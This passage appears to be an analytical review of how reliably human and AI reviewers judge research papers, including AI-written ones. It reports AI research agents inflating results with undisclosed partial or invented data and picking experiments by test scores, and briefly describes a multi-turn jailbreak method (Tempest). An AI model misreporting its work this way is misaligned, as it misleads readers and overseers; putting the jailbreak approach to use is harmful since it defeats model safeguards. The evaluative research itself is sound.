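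Tests on real errors are a useful check on tests with planted ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of papers with errors that their authors acknowledged or that led to retraction. The best model it tested found 21.1% of the flawed equations and proofs in the mathematics and computer science papers. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that a single request to a current model finds more than half. These figures may be slightly too high, since a model can get credit for identifying the flawed theorem even if its reason is wrong.

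Reviewers find it harder to recognise a fabricated paper than to catch an honest mistake. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reviewers detected fabricated papers barely more often than chance.

### Do different AI reviewers miss the same errors?

In these results, AI reviewers often missed the same errors, so combining them helped less than the formula for independent reviewers predicts. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same reviewing program with six models, which each found between 33.0% and 71.6% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, all six together would have missed about 0.7% of the errors. They missed 16.7%, about 24 times as many. Given their detection rates, Litvak's eleven systems should together have missed nothing if their misses were independent, but all eleven overlooked the same seven omissions. Running one model three times on the same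 papers found nothing new.

Combining AI reviewers helps more when they work by different methods. In the astrophysics papers, the errors found by Skepthical and Claude Code were only weakly correlated, and almost uncorrelated for citations and numbers. Given the weak correlation, the two together should find about 83% of the errors, compared with 71% for Skepthical alone and 89% if they were fully independent. A laboratory that wants a second AI opinion would therefore do better to choose a system that checks papers in a different way than to use another model with the same instructions.

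### False alarms

The last column of the table shows the share of a reviewer's criticisms that are clearly wrong, not the share of sound papers that a check wrongly flags. Skepthical made 106 criticisms of the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only three were clearly false. Most of the others described real, or at least arguable, problems.

A reviewer that finds seven things to criticise in every paper is useful to an author who wants to improve a draft. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to believe a paper, because it criticises sound and unsound papers alike. Someone still has to judge whether any of the seven criticisms undermines the conclusion. GPT-5.5 made nine clearly false criticisms of the 15 unaltered machine learning papers, so a conference that rejected papers based only on its reviews would have rejected some of them for errors they didn't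 contain.

Objections to mathematics were the least trustworthy. Among those raised by the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general criticisms. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a shorter list of things to look for, it found 69% of the astrophysics errors instead of 61%, but the share of its criticisms that were false rose from 3.4% to 17.1%. AI judges made nearly all of these assessments, and humans checked error detection for only one paper.

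Users noticed the same weakness when Nguyen and colleagues put their reviewer online and collected votes on its comments from 1,360 reviews. Favourable votes outnumbered unfavourable ones by 1.44 to 1, and people complained mostly about false alarms and trivial points. False alarms are also hard to count in ordinary papers, because a criticism that looks mistaken may be the first report of a real error. For this reason, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* recommends that experts check what the models flag.

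### Applying these results to machine-made papers

Human reviewers would probably miss as much in a machine-made paper as in a human one. Godlee's reviewers found about the same number of errors whether or not they knew who had written the paper. If an agent's paper contains a visible mistake like those planted in the BMJ trials, a sensible first guess is that each reviewer has around a 30% chance of catching it. That guess is uncertain because Schroter and colleagues warn that results for medical trials may not hold for other kinds of study, and no comparable experiment exists for alignment papers.

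The planted flaws are less likely to resemble those in an AI agent's paper. Bohannon and the medical editors needed mistakes that a competent reader could find in the text, or their tests would have been unfair. An agent's mistakes may instead be in its code or in discarded runs, and if Bowkis and colleagues are right, training on human approval removes the visible ones first. An agent that tries 150 methods and reports the luckiest can mislead readers without writing a false sentence, because its paper leaves out the other attempts. Every system in Litvak's test failed to notice omissions.

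The trials can still give a rough idea of how strongly acceptance suggests that a paper is sound. Suppose a paper is equally likely to be sound or to have one serious flaw, and reviewers never reject a sound paper. The first row of the table assumes three independent reviewers, each with a 30% chance of noticing the flaw. The second adds editors who ignore valid objections as often as those in Bohannon's trial did, in 16 of 36 cases. Those editors worked for much weaker journals than the BMJ, so this row is deliberately pessimistic. The third assumes, like the first, that editors always act on valid objections, but gives each reviewer only a 5% chance of noticing the flaw.

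| Assumption | Flawed papers that pass | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a pass, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible flaw, editors heed every objection | 34% | 2.9 | 74% |
| Visible flaw, editors ignore 44% of objections | 64% | 1.6 | 61% |
| Hidden flaw, editors heed every objection | 86% | 1.2 | 54% |

AI reviewers could improve on this by running the code and recalculating every number where people don't have time to. But the errors in these tests came from people or from a model told to corrupt someone else's paper. None of the tests used mistakes that an agent had made unknowingly in its own research, which a reviewer built on the same model seems most likely to miss. To measure how often reviewers miss such mistakes, researchers could collect alignment experiments by agents, have people determine by hand which are sound, and give both the sound and unsound ones to reviewers with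 the code and logs. This would also show how often sound papers pass, which the hoaxes and the BMJ trials never measured.

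## Do reviewers agree, and what would agreement show?

Another way to test reviewers is to give two groups the same paper and see whether their verdicts match. Leike draws on such an experiment in his case for relying on reviewers.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two committees that each reject most papers will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

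Kappa is 1 if the committees always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce.

In 2014, NeurIPS had two independent committees review about a tenth of its submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), written by that year's programme chairs, reports the results for 166 papers. Both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they split on the other 43, so they agreed on 74.1%. One committee accepted 43 papers in all and the other 44. If they had chosen those numbers of papers at random, they would on average both have accepted 6.9% of the papers and both rejected 54.5%, for a chance agreement of 61.3%. Kappa is therefore (74.1 − 61.3) / (100 − 61.3), or 0.33.

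NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers. The two committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, with 99 in common, and disagreed on 203 (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The 2014 figure was about the same, although submissions had increased more than fivefold by 2021.

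| Decision | Papers | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, 2014 | 166 | 74.1% | 61.3% | 0.33 |
| Accept or reject, 2021 | 882 | 77.0% | 64.9% | 0.34 |
| Accept or reject, 2021, without withdrawn papers | 764 | 73.4% | 61.3% | 0.31 |
| Oral or spotlight, 2021 | 882 | 94.6% | 94.1% | 0.08 |

The third row leaves out 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues count these as agreements, but no committee decided on them.

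### Leike's 94%

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike writes that the committees "agree on accepting oral/spotlight-rated papers 94% of the time". Orals and spotlights are the small share of accepted papers that the conference selects for special attention. When one committee chose a paper for an oral or spotlight, the other accepted it, in any form, in only 28 of 54 cases. That is 52%, hardly better than the 49% for accepted papers in general. The 94% figure therefore doesn't mean, as a reader would naturally assume, that the other committee nearly always accepted these papers.

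Leike doesn't show how he got 94%, but it matches a different quantity, the rate at which the two committees agreed on whether a paper should be an oral or spotlight. One committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, with only three in common. They disagreed on 48 papers and agreed on the other 834, or 94.6%. Nearly all of those 834 were papers neither had chosen. If the lists had shared no papers, the committees would still have agreed on 93.9%. Chance alone would produce 94.1% agreement, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.08.

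The organisers' figures for this threshold differ slightly. Their first report, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, puts the improvement over chance at 3%, while the 2023 report puts it at 8%, which the published counts support. The text of the later report also gives a disagreement rate of 5.8%, but its table implies 5.4%. A rate of 5.8% would produce an improvement of roughly 3%. It would also mean 94.2% agreement, which is probably where Leike's number comes from. On any of these figures, the committees agreed very little about which papers were best.

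Leike also compares the 77% with the 70–80% agreement among the people who rated outputs for OpenAI, and finds the agreement at NeurIPS impressive. The raw percentages aren't comparable, because they don't correct for chance agreement. If the raters were choosing the better of two answers, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance, so their kappa would be between 0.4 and 0.6, higher than the committees' 0.34.

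Leike is right that reviewers were clearly responding to something in the papers, though less strongly than the 77% and 94% figures suggest. On the main decision, the two committees accepted 99 papers in common, where chance would have given about 46. A paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee rejected.

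### Why committees split

Many of the splits were close calls. The area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go up or down a level, and leaving out splits on papers marked this way lowers the disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed the people in charge of the disputed papers what the other committee had written, and received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

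Differences in taste explain much of the remaining disagreement. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each 2014 review score as the sum of three parts: a view of the paper that all reviewers share, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they corrected for harshness, personal opinion accounted for half of the variation in scores. This is to be expected, because reviewers score novelty and significance as well as rigour. Taste matters even more in choosing orals and spotlights, because the organisers also consider which papers will interest a broad audience.

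Some splits went beyond taste, because one committee found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. NeurIPS rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, including a spotlight, because of what the organisers considered a fatal flaw. In a normal year each paper goes to one committee, so whether anyone finds such a flaw depends partly on who reviews the paper. The committees also disagreed about which papers raised ethical concerns. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with three in common.

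The experiment itself may have affected the results. Researchers with duplicated papers had to answer two sets of reviews, and some put much more work into the copy with the better scores. For 50 papers, the authors replied only to the more favourable reviews.

### Other conferences and journals

No other large conference has run this experiment, but Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimates what it would show at ICLR. Huang, an independent researcher, used 134,912 public reviews from 2017 to 2025 to separate differences between papers from differences between reviewers, then simulated two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, depending on the year. Huang found no reliable sign that decisions were becoming more or less consistent.

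The true figures may be somewhat higher. When Huang tested the method against NeurIPS 2021, assuming four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, while the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that weren't withdrawn. ICLR reviewers see one another's comments before finalizing their scores, and the method counts some of the resulting agreement as a shared view of the paper. It also models the area chair's decision as a fixed rule. When Huang added some randomness to that decision, the prediction rose to 25.7%.

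Individual reviewers agree less than committees do, because a committee averages several opinions. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of papers using reviewers' scores for 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Scores from different reviewers put the two papers in the same order 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For journals, the standard meta-analysis, *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010), combined 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts and found an average kappa of 0.17. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes agreement on grant proposals as typically modest too, and attributes this more to reviewers caring about different aspects of a proposal than to incompetence.

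Reviewers don't seem to disagree more than usual about papers written by machines. Volunteers reviewed papers from the automated research system described in *FARS* (2026). Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, 28.4% received identical overall ratings and another 47.4% received ratings one level apart, which is similar to the spread at ordinary venues.

### Twelve papers, submitted again

The most famous experiment on this subject is much smaller. In *Peer-Review Practices of Psychological Journals* (1982), Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 articles by psychologists from prestigious American departments to the journals that had published them 18 to 32 months earlier. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". Editors or reviewers recognised three of the articles. The journals rejected eight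 of the remaining nine, in many cases for "serious methodological flaws".

Critics pointed out that Peters and Ceci had no comparison group, so their result doesn't prove that reviewers favour famous institutions, though people often cite it as proof. They didn't resubmit any articles under the original names, so nobody knows how many the journals would have rejected with those names attached. The journals turned down about 80% of what they received. If their second decisions were unrelated to their first, they would have rejected at least eight of nine articles 44% of the time, even without any prejudice against unknown authors.

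That defence attributes the reviewers' decisions largely to luck rather than snobbery. If the journals had been as consistent as NeurIPS, where an accepted paper has about a 51% chance of rejection by another committee, there would be only about a 2% chance of at least eight rejections out of nine. So either these journals were less consistent than NeurIPS, or something else counted against the articles, such as the unknown institutions or findings that were no longer new, but nine articles are too few to tell which.

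The complaints about methods are more relevant to soundness than the number of rejections is. The earlier reviewers had read the same experiments and presumably either missed those flaws or thought them minor. If the later reviewers were right, the journals had published weak work by well-known people. If the later reviewers were wrong, they had rejected good work for faults it didn't have.

### Do reviewers at least make the same criticisms?

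Two committees can reach the same decision for different reasons, so Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, compared what the NeurIPS 2021 reviewers wrote. They took the 298 duplicated papers with public reviews, had an AI model split the reviews and decision notes into 25,868 separate claims, and matched claims that raised the same issue.

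The seven or eight people who reviewed a typical paper across both committees raised 27 different issues, 81% of which were each mentioned by only one reviewer. When a reviewer on one committee made a claim, someone on the other committee also made it about a third of the time, even when Liu and colleagues counted the same point at a different level of detail as a match.

To estimate how many issues a larger group would raise, Liu and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area. If a survey finds many species only once, it has probably missed many others. They estimated that one reviewer raises about 6.4% of the issues that an unlimited number of similar reviewers would raise, and that a committee raises 18%.

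These issues include opinions, requests for more experiments and praise as well as errors, so 6.4% is not a detection rate and doesn't conflict with the roughly 30% of planted errors that medical reviewers found. It does suggest that a list of criticisms depends heavily on who wrote it.

The criticisms were also often wrong. For 101 papers, Liu and colleagues had the AI model Grok 4.5 compare each checkable claim with the paper's text. It found passages that contradicted 18.2% of the concrete claims, such as that the paper omits a particular baseline, and passages that confirmed 34.1%. It couldn't clearly settle the rest. In a test with 50 known answers, it got 48 right.

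The 18.2% is uncertain because the model checked the published versions, not the manuscripts the reviewers read. Most of the contradicted claims were about something missing, which the authors may have added in response to the review. But the model could count a claim as wrong only if it found a contradicting passage, so it will have missed some mistaken criticisms.

Grok 4.5 contradicted and confirmed the criticisms that both committees made at almost the same rates as those that only one committee made, with differences of at most 0.8 percentage points. Yet Liu and colleagues found that area chairs mentioned 5.7% of the issues that one reviewer had raised, 27.1% of those that two had raised, and 56.5% of those that three or more had raised. Whether an issue was correct made no detectable difference to whether the area chairs mentioned it.

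### The same kappa with and without sound judgement

Kappa measures how much two sets of decisions agree, so it can't show how accurate either set is. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers based on how many references they contain. The committees would agree perfectly, but their decisions would be useless.

The real NeurIPS figures are just as ambiguous. Suppose 406 of the 882 papers in 2021 were contenders, and each committee independently accepted 49.4% of the contenders and rejected all the non-contenders. The committees would both accept about 99 papers and disagree on about 203, as they actually did, and kappa would be 0.34.

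If the contenders are the sound papers, an acceptance proves that a paper is sound. But the contenders could instead be the well-written papers on fashionable topics. If sound work is as common among those as among the other papers, an acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of soundness. The experiment would produce the same numbers in both cases. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from agreement rates.

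Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because two opposite verdicts can't both be right. If every paper had one correct decision, two committees that disagreed on 23% of papers would be wrong at least 11.5% of the time on average. The error rate would be higher if both committees sometimes made the same mistake.

Cortes and Lawrence checked the quality of the decisions by looking up how often the 2014 submissions had been cited seven years later. Review scores had no correlation with citations among accepted papers, but the correlation was 0.22 among the rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. This is some evidence that the scores are informative, but citations measure influence, and researchers can cite a wrong result for years.

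Cortes and Lawrence also argue that inconsistency has an advantage. If all committees share a prejudice, they will reject the same kind of paper every time. If their judgments vary, a paper that one committee wrongly rejects may succeed with the next. The same reasoning applies to wrongly accepted papers, since a second committee may catch what the first missed.

### AI reviewers agree more than people

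AI reviewers can be very consistent. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, imitated the NeurIPS experiment with AI committees built on four models from OpenAI and Google. Each committee ranked the papers by comparing them in pairs and accepted the top quarter. Committees from the same model family disagreed less often than the human committees had, but some pairs from different families disagreed more often than chance. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AI judges can give a more reliable signal of quality than human review. But when two runs of one model agree, this mostly shows that the model repeats its judgments, including the mistaken ones.

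*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) compared AI and human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR in 2026. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviewers also asked the same questions about very different papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the human reviewers' most common phrases appeared in fewer than 1%.

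Human scores are noisy, so a low correlation with them doesn't by itself show that the AI reviewers are wrong. If 40% of the variation in a human reviewer's score came from the paper and the rest from the reviewer, even a perfect judge of the paper would have a correlation of only about 0.63 with that score (the square root of 0.4). Still, the AI reviewers' correlation of 0.15 is far below that, so they were mostly responding to something that the human reviewers weren't. Human scores also predicted the conference's decisions better than AI scores did, but partly because the decision-makers had read the human reviews.

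AI judges may agree with each other because they share a preference for polished writing. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared two models with human experts as judges of AI-written literature reviews. The models agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every aspect, even where they matched the experts poorly. According to *LitReview Arena*, the likely explanation is that both models give high scores to fluent, well-formatted text and too little weight to whether the cited papers support the claims.

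### How much is a second AI opinion worth?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

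In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same with newer models. They asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers, using pairs that already had trusted labels. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right 93.3% of the time, because the models made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

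Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* (rho), it is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For these three models, *ρ* was 0.56, so together they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five weaker models had a *ρ* of 0.21 and provided about as much as 3.5 independent judges. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as leading models from the same company, so a laboratory can't get independent opinions just by using a competitor's model.

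Whether reviewers judge independently can greatly affect how much their approvals should raise a reader's confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI reviewer passes 90% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Three passes from independent reviewers would multiply the odds that the paper is sound by 27. Three passes from reviewers that always agree would multiply them by only 3. A reader who sees only the three approvals can't tell which calculation applies.

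Mixing strong and weak judges makes a panel's errors more independent, since the two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07. But the weak judges don't help much if they make too many mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three leading models alone.

Research on AI reviewers depends on the same kind of agreement. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers, then had three models from different companies judge whether each review had found each error. All three agreed on 93.5% of 4,084 verdicts. Most of the verdicts may well be right, because the task was probably easy. The models already knew what the error was and only had to look for it in the review. But they would also agree if all three tended to give credit for a vague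 remark near the right passage.

Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers before relying on their votes, to measure how often they err and how often they err on the same examples. No such set exists yet for alignment papers.

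## AI-written papers that passed review

Human reviewers have accepted several AI-written papers. The best-documented test took place in 2025 at a workshop of the ICLR conference. Workshops are smaller meetings where researchers present preliminary work. This one, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was for papers about promising ideas that had failed.

The papers came from The AI Scientist, a program that Sakana AI built with university researchers. It directs several commercial language models. Given a broad topic, it proposes ideas, searches for earlier work, runs experiments and writes the paper. It tries many versions of the code, and a language model chooses the most promising to develop. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* reports that the system produced a passable paper within 15 hours, for about $140.

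### Three papers among 43

With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of the 43 papers under review. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual threshold for acceptance and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers scored below the threshold. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that the organisers therefore skipped the final step, at which they could still have rejected it. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* paper about the system, reports that the organisers later said they would in all likelihood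 have accepted it.

Lu and colleagues call this kind of submission "an AI scientist Turing test". In Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. The workshop test measured only the papers' scores and whether they were accepted. It didn't ask reviewers to guess which papers were AI-written, and even if it had, a reviewer who answered "human" for every paper would have been right 93% of the time.

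People also chose which papers to submit. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2025) reports that the system produced about 40 ideas, from which the team picked three. The system carried out each of these several times, and the team picked the best manuscript for each idea. Nobody edited the code or the text. Yamada and colleagues compare the selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready for review.

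That is a reasonable way to find out whether the system can ever write an acceptable paper. It doesn't show how often the system does so, and Yamada and colleagues say they weren't trying to measure that.

### What one pass in three supports

One pass in three attempts gives a 95% confidence interval (Clopper-Pearson) for the pass rate of about 1% to 91%. The interval applies only to papers that the team had selected, and the rate for unselected papers is presumably lower.

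The workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If someone submitted three papers of the workshop's usual quality, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time, and at most one 22% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with a system as good as the workshop's typical author, but also with a much worse one. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist who was not involved, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could have done as well.

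Acceptance at a venue that takes 70% of papers can't be strong evidence that a paper is sound. Suppose half of the submissions are sound. Even if reviewers accepted every sound paper, they would also have to accept 40% of the unsound ones to reach 70%. The likelihood ratio would be at most 2.5, so acceptance could raise a reader's confidence that a paper is sound from 50% to at most 71%.

### Faults that the reviewers did not mention

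The paper that passed review is about whether neural networks can handle new combinations of familiar parts. The AI Scientist added a training penalty that was supposed to help them do this, tested it on made-up arithmetic expressions, and reported that it didn't help.

When the team examined the code, it found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%. If 57% of the test examples had also appeared in training and the network had memorised them, a test score of 80% would mean that the network got only 53% of the new examples right. The overlap is a serious problem for a paper about how networks cope with new examples.

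Other faults were visible in the manuscript. One caption misinterpreted a graph, and another graph contradicted the text by showing that one type of network clearly outperformed another. The paper also credited a well-known type of network, the LSTM, to a 2016 textbook instead of its inventors. Yamada and colleagues print two of the three reviews and summarise all of them. The reviewers asked for a better explanation of the penalty, more types of network and more tasks. Neither the printed reviews nor the summary mentions the overlap or the mistakes about the graphs.

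The paper was also unclear about what the penalty applied to. The code applied it to the embeddings (the numbers that represent each input symbol), but a reader could easily think it applied to the hidden states (the network's running memory of what it has read). The reviewer who gave the paper a 7, with a confidence of 4 out of 5, made this mistake and praised the idea of "squeezing" the hidden states. The other printed review has a confidence of 2, which on the workshop's form means the reviewer quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

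The team judged none of its three papers good enough for the main conference. It still considered this one technically sound and a borderline acceptance for the workshop, which seems generous given the overlap. Jeff Clune, one of the team's leaders, told Scientific American that the papers "are okay but not great".

### An automated reviewer that predicts human decisions

Three papers are too few to compare versions of a system, so the team built an AI reviewer to score many more. It runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, follows the NeurIPS guidelines and writes five reviews of each paper. The model then acts as an area chair and combines the reviews into one decision.

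Lu and colleagues tested this reviewer on papers that ICLR had already accepted or rejected. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Random guessing gives 50%. For comparison, they calculated how well one NeurIPS committee's decisions predicted the other's in the 2021 experiment.

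| Judge | Accepted papers it accepts | Rejected papers it rejects | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One NeurIPS committee, compared with the other | 48% | 83% | 66% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR papers from 2017–2024 | 83% | 55% | 69% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR papers from 2025 | 83% | 48% | 66% |

The 2025 papers are the fairer test, because o4-mini may have seen the earlier decisions in its training data. Sakana AI (2026) concludes that the reviewer "matches human performance". The balanced accuracies are similar, but the NeurIPS committee was strict, while the automated reviewer is lenient and accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected in 2025. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the two conferences receive different papers.

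A larger problem is that the correct answer in this test is whatever the conference decided. If ICLR accepted a paper with a hidden data leak, the automated reviewer gets credit for accepting it too. A reviewer with 100% balanced accuracy would reproduce all the conference's mistakes.

An imperfect copy of human judgement can be much less informative than the original. Suppose, with the invented rates used earlier, that a committee accepts 50% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.67. Suppose also that the automated reviewer accepts 83% of what the committee accepts and 52% of what it rejects, and can't otherwise tell sound papers from unsound ones. It will accept 67.5% of sound papers and 61.3% of unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.10. An AI reviewer might notice errors that people miss, which would raise the ratio, but rejecting a paper for such an error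 would count as a mistake if the reviewer were tested against human decisions.

An automated reviewer gave The AI Scientist's papers higher scores when the team used newer language models or let the system run more experiments, a pattern Sakana AI calls a "scaling law" of science. Newer models probably produce better research, but they also write more convincingly, and the reviewer's scores can't separate the two effects.

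### Zochi's conference paper

ACL, the leading conference on language processing, is much more selective than the workshop. ACL (2025) reports more than 8,300 submissions and 1,700 acceptances to the main conference, or about one in five. One of the accepted papers came from Zochi, an AI system made by Intology. According to Intology's *zochi publishes a paper*, the paper's final score put it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

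The subject is also closer to alignment research. Zochi developed Tempest, an automatic method for jailbreaking a chatbot over several turns of conversation. Tempest explores many conversations at once and builds on replies in which the chatbot partly complies. Intology reports a 97% success rate against GPT-4.

People chose the general topic of new jailbreaking methods, made the figures, corrected the formatting and fixed minor writing errors. They also checked all the results and code before submission and wrote the replies to the reviewers. The replies may have affected the decision. The checks matter most for whether the results are right, because conference reviewers rarely do anything similar. The acceptance is therefore evidence about Zochi and its human checkers together.

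Intology submitted only this paper, which it had judged worth publishing. With one pass in one attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is 2.5% to 100%.

The Vector Institute's July 2026 article *The AI Scientist* states that no AI-generated paper has yet met the standard of a main conference. That contradicts Intology's claim, unless Zochi's paper doesn't count as AI-generated because humans helped with it. Testing a paper written without human help may be hard at ICLR, because its main conference doesn't allow purely AI-written submissions.

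### Newer systems and larger comparisons

AI research systems have improved a great deal since then. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon et al., 2026) describes a Google system that worked on 107 problems from recent papers at leading conferences. It beat the best published human result on 86 of them, and its average improvement across the set was 25.2%. Two AI reviewers gave its papers higher average scores than accepted papers from ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025.

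The improvements on the problems are better evidence of ability than those scores, because they don't depend on how well the system writes. Nam and colleagues also audited each paper against its code and found that the reported numbers were reproducible. We therefore shouldn't assume that the AI Scientist's faults in 2025 are typical of current systems. But the scores came from AI reviewers, so they don't show whether human reviewers would accept the papers in a blind review.

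Other agents did much worse with an AI reviewer. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares 117 papers by three coding agents and 102 by the automated research system FARS with 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025. The reviewer recommended accepting 76% of the human papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. All four AI systems scored below the rejected human papers, with recommendations to accept 41% of Claude Code's papers, 21.6% of FARS's, 12.8% of Codex's and 5.1% of Kimi Code's.

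At a conference held on AiraXiv, a publishing platform for human and AI authors, people accepted some AI-written papers and rejected others (*AiraXiv*, 2026). AI reviewers gave the AI-written papers lower average scores than the human-written ones, among both accepted and rejected papers, so they didn't simply prefer AI-written prose. The correlation between their scores and the human decisions was 0.43.

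### What code and logs reveal

Most of these comparisons judge the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) instead examined how two systems, The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, did their research. The researchers invented a task that neither system could have seen before, in which a model had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

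In one experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a properly trained and tested model should score no higher than about 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist-v2 reported a score above the limit in five of 20 runs, including three scores of 100%. It had used only part of the data or made up its own, rather than training on the test data, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper.

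Another experiment tested how the systems choose which result to report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on both training and test data. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. Test scores shouldn't influence the choice, so the reversal should have made no difference.

| System | Chose the candidate with the worst training results, original scores | Same candidate, test scores reversed |
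|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 0% | 49% |

The AI Scientist-v2 therefore tended to pick whatever did best on the test. When it could see earlier researchers' scores on the benchmarks, it also picked more easy ones, which rose from 18% to 47% of its choices. Agent Laboratory usually just took the first four benchmarks on the list.

Luo and colleagues then used an AI auditor, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for such problems. For each of four kinds of flaw, it examined 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio when the auditor reports no flaw.

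| What the auditor saw | Flawed projects it flagged | Projects without the flaw it flagged | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio of a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47% | 44% | 51% | 1.05 |
| Paper, logs and code | 78% | 30% | 74% | 3.2 |

A clean report based on the paper alone was almost no evidence that the flaw was absent. If the report also drew on the logs and code, a reader who started out 50% confident that the flaw was absent would become 76% confident. Adding the logs and code helped most with data leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%.

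The experiment may understate how much a paper reveals. Some flaws were rare in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues added them by hand, for example by changing the code and logs so that test data entered training. If the paper stayed the same, no reader could have found the flaw in it. But a real leak can be just as hard to find from the paper, as the overlap in The AI Scientist's workshop paper shows.

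### Borrowed ideas

Reviewers can also miss a problem because they aren't looking for it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents contained plagiarism and to search for the sources. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals, four proposals from an earlier study and ten papers that The AI Scientist's makers had published as examples.

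The experts rated each document from 1 (original) to 5 (a direct copy of an existing method). Gupta and Pruthi counted a 4 or 5 as plagiarism and asked the source papers' authors to confirm it. They confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Including another six cases, in which the authors couldn't be reached, would bring the total to 36%. Three of The AI Scientist's ten example papers were among the confirmed cases.

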